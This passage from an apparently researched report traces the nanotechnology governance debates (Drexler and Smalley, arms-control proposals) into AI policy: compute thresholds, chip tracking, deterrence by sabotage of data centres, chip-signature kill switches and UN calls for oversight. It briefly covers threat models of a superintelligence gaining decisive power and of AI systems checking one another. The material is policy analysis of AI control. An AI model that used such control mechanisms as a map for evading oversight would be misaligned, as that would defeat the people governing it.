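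The "fat fingers" problem is a lack of space. When an atom bonds to a surface, its neighbours shift as well, so Smalley thought the robot would have to hold perhaps a dozen atoms at once. Since the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, that many fingers would not fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre across. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom bonded to the finger carrying it may not come off in the intended place.

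Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping every atom. They bring molecules together in the right position, and the forces between the atoms complete the reaction. An assembler's tool would work the same way, with the workpiece's own bonds holding the neighbouring atoms in place.

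Drexler's technical work also contained an answer on stickiness. The designer picks a tool that binds its cargo less strongly than the workpiece will, so that the cargo stays behind when the tool pulls away. Heat occasionally upsets this, with odds of roughly

exp(−Δ*E* ÷ *kT*)

where Δ*E* is the difference between the two binding energies and *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion at temperature *T*. If the difference is 35 times *kT*, the odds are below one in 10¹⁵. The formula covers only this one kind of error, however, and does not rule out some other, unwanted reaction.

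Baum (2003) published the rest of the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now allowed that a machine might use something like enzymes, which the Foresight Institute took as a concession. But he added that enzymes generally need water, and that a machine that depended on them could make the materials found in living things but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and work without enzymes. Smalley's next point, which I think is his hardest to dismiss, was that pushing two molecules together is not enough, because many atoms have to move in a particular way during a reaction and something must guide them all.

 

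Neither man settled the debate, because Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler did not propose and Drexler had not produced a working set of tools. The Ottawa experiments of 2026 have since placed carbon atoms one by one in a vacuum, with no enzymes or water, so Smalley was wrong to rule out this kind of chemistry. But the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of completing 18 steps is 0.97¹⁸, or about 58 per cent. For 100 steps it is under 5 per cent, and even a tiny machine part would need many more steps.

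In 2006, the National Research Council also left open whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Its committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices, but noted that errors accumulate as a product gains parts. It chose to consider Drexler's larger idea, molecular manufacturing, although the act had not required this, and concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and recommended funding researchers who could test such ideas by experiment.

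### Why governments did so little

The dispute explains part of the official silence about assemblers. Ministers could justify waiting when a Nobel laureate said such machines were impossible, and Ibrügger's conditional treaty reflects the same uncertainty. But the published exchange appeared only two days before President Bush signed the American act, too late to have shaped it. Smalley's 2001 article may have had more influence.

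The dispute over assemblers cannot explain why governments also passed over Altmann's proposals. Small robots, metal-free guns and armed drones did not depend on assemblers, and Smalley did not dispute that they could be built. Other causes must have mattered at least as much.

Money was one factor in how governments responded to the treaty proposals. Congress wanted the United States to lead the world in nanotechnology, while a committee of the British parliament complained that Britain was investing too little. Businesses also had reason to distance themselves from Drexler. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, described an attack on Drexler's "fantasies" by the industry spokesman Mark Modzelewski, and argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. Howard, quoting Joy, added that there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

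The timing was also bad for treaties. Howard thought that arms-control diplomats were overstretched and that, after September 2001, officials assumed nanotechnology would help against terrorism. Altmann blamed the US government's pursuit of military superiority and its preference for acting alone. Nanoparticles, by contrast, were already in shops and factories, and regulators could deal with them under existing laws.

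### From nanotechnology to autonomous weapons

Of Altmann's ideas, those on armed uncrewed vehicles had the most lasting influence. In 2009 he joined the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow in founding the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Gubrud later became a member. The committee helped set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in 2013.

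That year Gubrud and Altmann returned to the problem of checking that a human had decided to fire. They proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors investigating a suspicious attack could then ask for the evidence. This would not reveal in advance what a weapon's software could do, but it would make it harder to invent a false account afterwards.

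Governments took much longer to act. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026), states at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, but states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to the same report. When Altmann made his proposal in 2005, most armed forces had no armed uncrewed vehicles, and he thought the main sacrifice would be the United States removing the missiles from its Predator drones.

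## How the choice between control and open development was restated for AI

Autonomous weapons were one link between the nanotechnology debate and artificial intelligence. Before 2005, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already made another by asking which dangerous technology should come first. Both concluded that well-designed machine intelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Later proposals for AI revisit the earlier choices about whether to keep a lead, ban the technology, build defensive shields or use inspectors. Some borrow openly from Drexler, while others only resemble what he and his critics wrote.

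### Which invention should come first

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the key passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology. Faster progress would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences, the gap Drexler had admitted in 1986. Bostrom thought nanotechnology would do little in return to make superintelligence safer.

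Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shared Yudkowsky's view that people who got nanotechnology first would have to survive two dangers instead of one. He assumed that somebody would build superintelligence sooner or later if it was possible. In a simple version of the argument, *n* is the risk of extinction from nanotechnology and *a* the risk from superintelligence:

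P(survival if superintelligence comes first) = 1 − *a*

P(survival if nanotechnology comes first) = (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

If superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 30 per cent risk, the chance of survival is 70 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 49 per cent if nanotechnology does. Bostrom gave no such figures, and the 70 per cent figure holds only if a benevolent superintelligence would remove the whole danger from nanotechnology.

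In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky said he believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology but considered this irrelevant. He instead compared how much success with each technology would reduce the danger from the other, and concluded that success with AI would help far more. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) added that nanotechnology might make matters worse by providing enormous computers, which would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a friendly one. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy*, had already listed superhuman AI among the things that strong nanotechnology would make possible.

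Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology soon. In 1999 he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, but his most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. Given these dates, den Otter, who had questioned Bostrom's uploading scheme two years earlier, recommended a spacecraft instead.

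### Changing the order instead of stopping

Bostrom's general policy, which he called differential technological development, was to try to slow down harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) offered it as a more promising answer to Bill Joy than banning whole fields. For nanotechnology, he wanted immune systems in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons. For biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to stay ahead of germ weapons.

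The policy requires less cooperation than relinquishment does. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2006 that a single well-funded group can speed up a technology, whereas slowing one down takes a large political majority and stopping it completely may take everyone's cooperation. Supporters of a defensive technology can therefore do some good without majority support.

Bostrom's policy still involved a race. If a technology had decisive military uses and nobody could verify a ban on it, he suggested ensuring that it developed faster in countries "we regard as responsible" than in potential enemies. This is close to Drexler's leading force, and the potential enemies would presumably object for the same reasons. Bostrom allowed that a ban might become verifiable later, as surveillance technology and international relations changed.

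Bostrom's case for building superintelligence early has a similar problem, because a government that believed his predictions would have good reason to race for AI. He expected the first superintelligence to invent molecular manufacturing and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He thought the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days, and he warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves. Gubrud had already remarked in 1997 that AI alone could create most of the dilemma he feared from assemblers.

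Bostrom wanted people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but those two aims conflict when projects compete. Carl Shulman (2011), then at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that an arms race might leave each competitor with too little reason to slow down, because an accident would threaten everybody while most of the benefit of finishing first would go to the winner. Yudkowsky had already written in 2001 that a project with a short lead would have to take its machine through the dangerous stage quickly. He thought that if computers became so powerful that careless methods worked best, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

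Under the simple formula, hurrying to reach superintelligence before nanotechnology can lower the chance of survival. If hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence from 30 to 55 per cent, the chance of survival with superintelligence first falls to 45 per cent, below the 49 per cent for facing nanotechnology first without hurrying. The case for hurrying is weaker still if nanotechnology is less dangerous or further away. If the risk from nanotechnology is 2 per cent, hurrying is a mistake if it raises the risk from superintelligence by more than about one and a half percentage points.

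By 2015 there had been no nanotechnology war and nobody had built an assembler, so AI developers had much more time than Yudkowsky had feared. The satirical post mocks the reasoning as well as the dates. It multiplies 10⁵² possible future lives by a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them, and concludes that donors should spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. The same criticism applies to anyone who multiplies a huge benefit by an invented probability. It does not apply to Bostrom's claim about the better order of development, which needs only a rough comparison of risks, but his "as soon as possible" depended on nanotechnology being close.

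### From relinquishment to a treaty

In 2001 Yudkowsky could see no possible means of relinquishing AI, though he has since changed his mind about stopping. He said that anyone who claimed they could turn the world away from computing should first show that they could rid it of nuclear weapons. Computing would keep getting cheaper, he argued, until AI was within reach of rogue states, then of small factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He also warned against rejecting a moderate risk for a small chance of escaping all danger. In his example, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk, and a 90 per cent risk of extinction otherwise, carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent. Accepting a definite risk of 20 per cent would be better.

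His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes an early step in the change, when he realised that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." By 2025 he thought nobody was ready. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on building superintelligence. States would jointly monitor powerful computer chips, and nobody could own more than a set number without monitoring. They suggested a limit as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They also wanted to outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, and thought governments must be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force if diplomacy failed.

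Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger changed far more than his way of comparing risks. The comparison he used in 2001 can support either position, depending on the estimated danger. A doubtful treaty is a poor substitute for a careful project with an 80 per cent chance of success, but even a treaty with a modest chance of working is worth trying if building the machine means almost certain extinction.

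In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a milder proposal with a broader group of supporters, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the terms of the argument between Joy and Kurzweil, the proposed prohibition could be described as fairly fine-grained relinquishment, since it leaves most uses of AI alone. Like Joy's essay, the statement is much clearer about what to give up than about how to enforce it.

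### Testing Drexler's objections

In 1986, Drexler raised two objections to a worldwide ban, and he applied them to both AI and nanotechnology. He argued that the research had no natural stopping point and that inspectors could not enforce a limit even if negotiators agreed on one.

His point about stopping has held up well, since ordinary computing led to capable AI in small steps, each with medical, commercial or military uses. A ban on "superintelligence" would prohibit a level of ability, which nobody can measure before building the system. Negotiators can instead limit something measurable in advance, such as the number of operations used to train a model. Inspectors would then have a clear limit to check, but it may not match the level of ability the ban is meant to prevent.

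AI has turned out to be easier to control by inspection than Drexler expected, at least for now. He wrote that software has no physical bulk, which is still true of a finished model. But companies train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much power as a town. In 2025 one company in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one company in the Netherlands could supply. Inspectors could look for the buildings from above and count the chips as they left the factory, which would have been impossible with microscopic replicators.

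Inspectors who count chips also do not have to judge a machine's values, which avoids a difficulty that Yudkowsky raised in 2001 about regulating friendliness. In his example, an inspector could fairly easily check whether designers had encrypted a replicator's plans, as the Foresight Guidelines told them to, but could not check whether programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching a machine its values. He therefore expected regulators to enforce features that merely looked safe.

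Thresholds based on training compute become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a model that advanced the field with fewer.

Any fixed limit will weaken in the same way. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about four years:

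years = ln(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2

If they need only a sixth as much each year, it will take about two and a half years. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a detailed agreement in 2025 that would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit would stay useful for longer than California's limit of 10²⁶, because it would also cover models trained with far fewer operations. But it too would have to keep falling.

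This is why supporters of a treaty also want to restrict research on algorithms, to which Drexler's objection applies almost as strongly as it did to nanotechnology. An idea for a better algorithm takes up no space, and a small group might test it on equipment that no inspector would notice. Large-scale tests still require a lot of computing power, so control over chips would slow most projects. Such control would probably work for some years, as Drexler expected of his own delaying tactics, but it would become harder to maintain each year.

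### A lead, or a threat to prevent one

Drexler wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to be careful. In AI, the value of a lead depends on how quickly others catch up. For example, the best model on public sale might be three months ahead of the best model anyone can download.

Three months is little time to design a defence or investigate a strange result. A company that paused for that long could expect to find a model about as good as its own product free online, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company with a stronger, unreleased model would have more time.

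A lead of three months would have been overwhelming for the factories Gubrud described, whose machines doubled every fifteen minutes. AI has not grown nearly so fast. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, then by his reasoning a three-month lead gives a ratio of

2^(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.7

which might win customers but would hardly disarm a rival. A race like this would give the leader little time for caution and little chance of domination. That could change if AI systems began to speed up AI research dramatically, because the same three months would then be worth much more.

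*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a secretive American crash programme to build superintelligence. China, they wrote, would see it as a bid for domination and might respond with force. Drexler had rejected an all-out secret effort to develop nanotechnology for much the same reason, though his concern was the Soviet Union.

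The three proposed deterrence instead. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would know that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and could go as far as bombing the data centre. The three also wanted governments to track advanced chips, much as they do nuclear materials, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. They modelled their proposal on nuclear deterrence, and the comparison with the debate over assemblers is this report's own.

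Phoenix had listed a preventive attack among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, but Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped that the threat of one would keep the peace. Their plan has an advantage that no plan for nanotechnology could have had, because a large data centre is easy to find and hard to move. It would work less well if important advances came from algorithms, because a rival would not know what to attack. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for domination, or an ordinary commercial training run might start a war.

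### Shields without a single owner

The Foresight Institute's multipolar active shield is the closest descendant of a nanotechnology proposal. It extends the active shield from *Engines of Creation* to cover engineered germs and robots. The institute wants to avoid two dangers. One person may be able to destroy civilisation if powerful technology spreads to everyone, and a world government that polices everyone may be just as destructive if it fails or is captured.

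The institute proposes a network of sensors and defensive machines belonging to many parties that distrust one another. If one part attacked, the rest would combine to stop it. The sensors would encrypt what they record and reveal it only when they detect something the parties have already agreed is dangerous. A bomb-sniffing dog works similarly, revealing only whether a bag contains explosives. The institute also mentions ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency that would have kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and later used a system without those protections.

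The ThinThread case is a problem for the proposal because it suggests that the people with the power to build such a network may prefer one without the safeguards. The institute admits that it has "no simple answer" to another old problem, that each side may attack before its rival's shield is ready. It also admits that it fears the shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover. The design depends on detecting physical signs of danger. Sensors can find a drone or a germ far more easily than a computer program's harmful purpose, so the institute deals with AI and computer attacks separately.

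Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a defensive strategy with AI in mind. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. D/acc is Bostrom's differential technological development with more emphasis on keeping power dispersed.

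Drexler knew that defences might not be ready in time, and Buterin suggested an emergency brake for that case in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large AI chips would run only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. By withholding the signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two while people prepared. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off only one country's chips.

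Buterin's scheme closely resembles the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's proposal for a nanofactory that would need a controller's permission to operate, although the similarity is not evidence that he borrowed the idea. His scheme is harder to abuse in one respect, because the people holding the keys would have to stop their own countries' chips too, whereas the nanofactory controller could have punished a single disobedient country. It shares the nanofactory plan's other weakness, since a government could take the chips apart or make its own without the lock. Chips already in use would also have no lock.

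### International oversight

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared that a global body might take twenty years to create. For AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing risks, with credible and independent oversight. He made the call on 23 November 2026 at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

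The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to verify risks, and that companies must be accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments held their makers to account. In September he had warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Max More had argued in 2000 that partial relinquishment would leave the most powerful tools to the worst people, but he wanted faster research in open societies, whereas Guterres wants verification.

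The Barbados summit also dealt with access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Phoenix and Treder had likewise paired strict control with cheap nanofactories for the poor, partly because people who are shut out have a reason to build their own. Access can conflict with control, because a country free to use AI entirely on its own terms would not have to accept anyone else's limits, and each new pool of chips would add another site to inspect.

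The American government has settled for much less than Guterres wants. In September President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also reports that the industry is divided. Leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. The Foresight Guidelines also relied on self-regulation, but their drafters were writing for an industry that did not exist, whereas the companies that signed in September already had the technology and strong commercial reasons to interpret their promises loosely.

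### Drexler on AI

Drexler has moved away from the idea of a single superintelligence on which Bostrom and Yudkowsky based their argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people had formed their ideas about advanced AI when real systems were rudimentary, and should revise them to fit the systems that now exist. He described a growing range of AI services, each doing a limited job. These services can help engineers build better ones, so progress may become very fast without any one machine rewriting itself. People could also use some systems to check the work of others.

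If he is right, a friendly machine may never take charge of the danger from nanotechnology, and it matters less which invention comes first. His view resembles his 1986 plan, in which "AI systems" would design the shields without ruling anybody. This view is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because a government could use a collection of obedient services to develop weapons as easily as medicine.

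Drexler now puts more weight on changing what governments want than on keeping a lead over rival states. In another talk from 2018, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that when a technology promises an enormous increase in wealth, rivals gain much more from sharing it safely than from fighting over the shares. Suppose two equal states could each become a million times richer in peace, or one could take everything and become two million times richer. If the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, taking everything is worth only about 5 per cent more than sharing. A state that would gain nothing from a failed attack should then attack only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent.

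That is a direct reply to Bostrom's 1997 view that a rival's half of the universe would be worth fighting for. In *Security without dystopia* and other essays on his website AI Prospects, Drexler adds that AI could let inspectors confirm that a country is keeping an agreement without learning all its secrets. He hopes that states could then build up defences together while reassuring each other. His case is strongest for governments that mainly want to be rich. The governments Gubrud described attacked because they were afraid of being attacked, and the prospect of great wealth would not reassure them unless the inspections worked.
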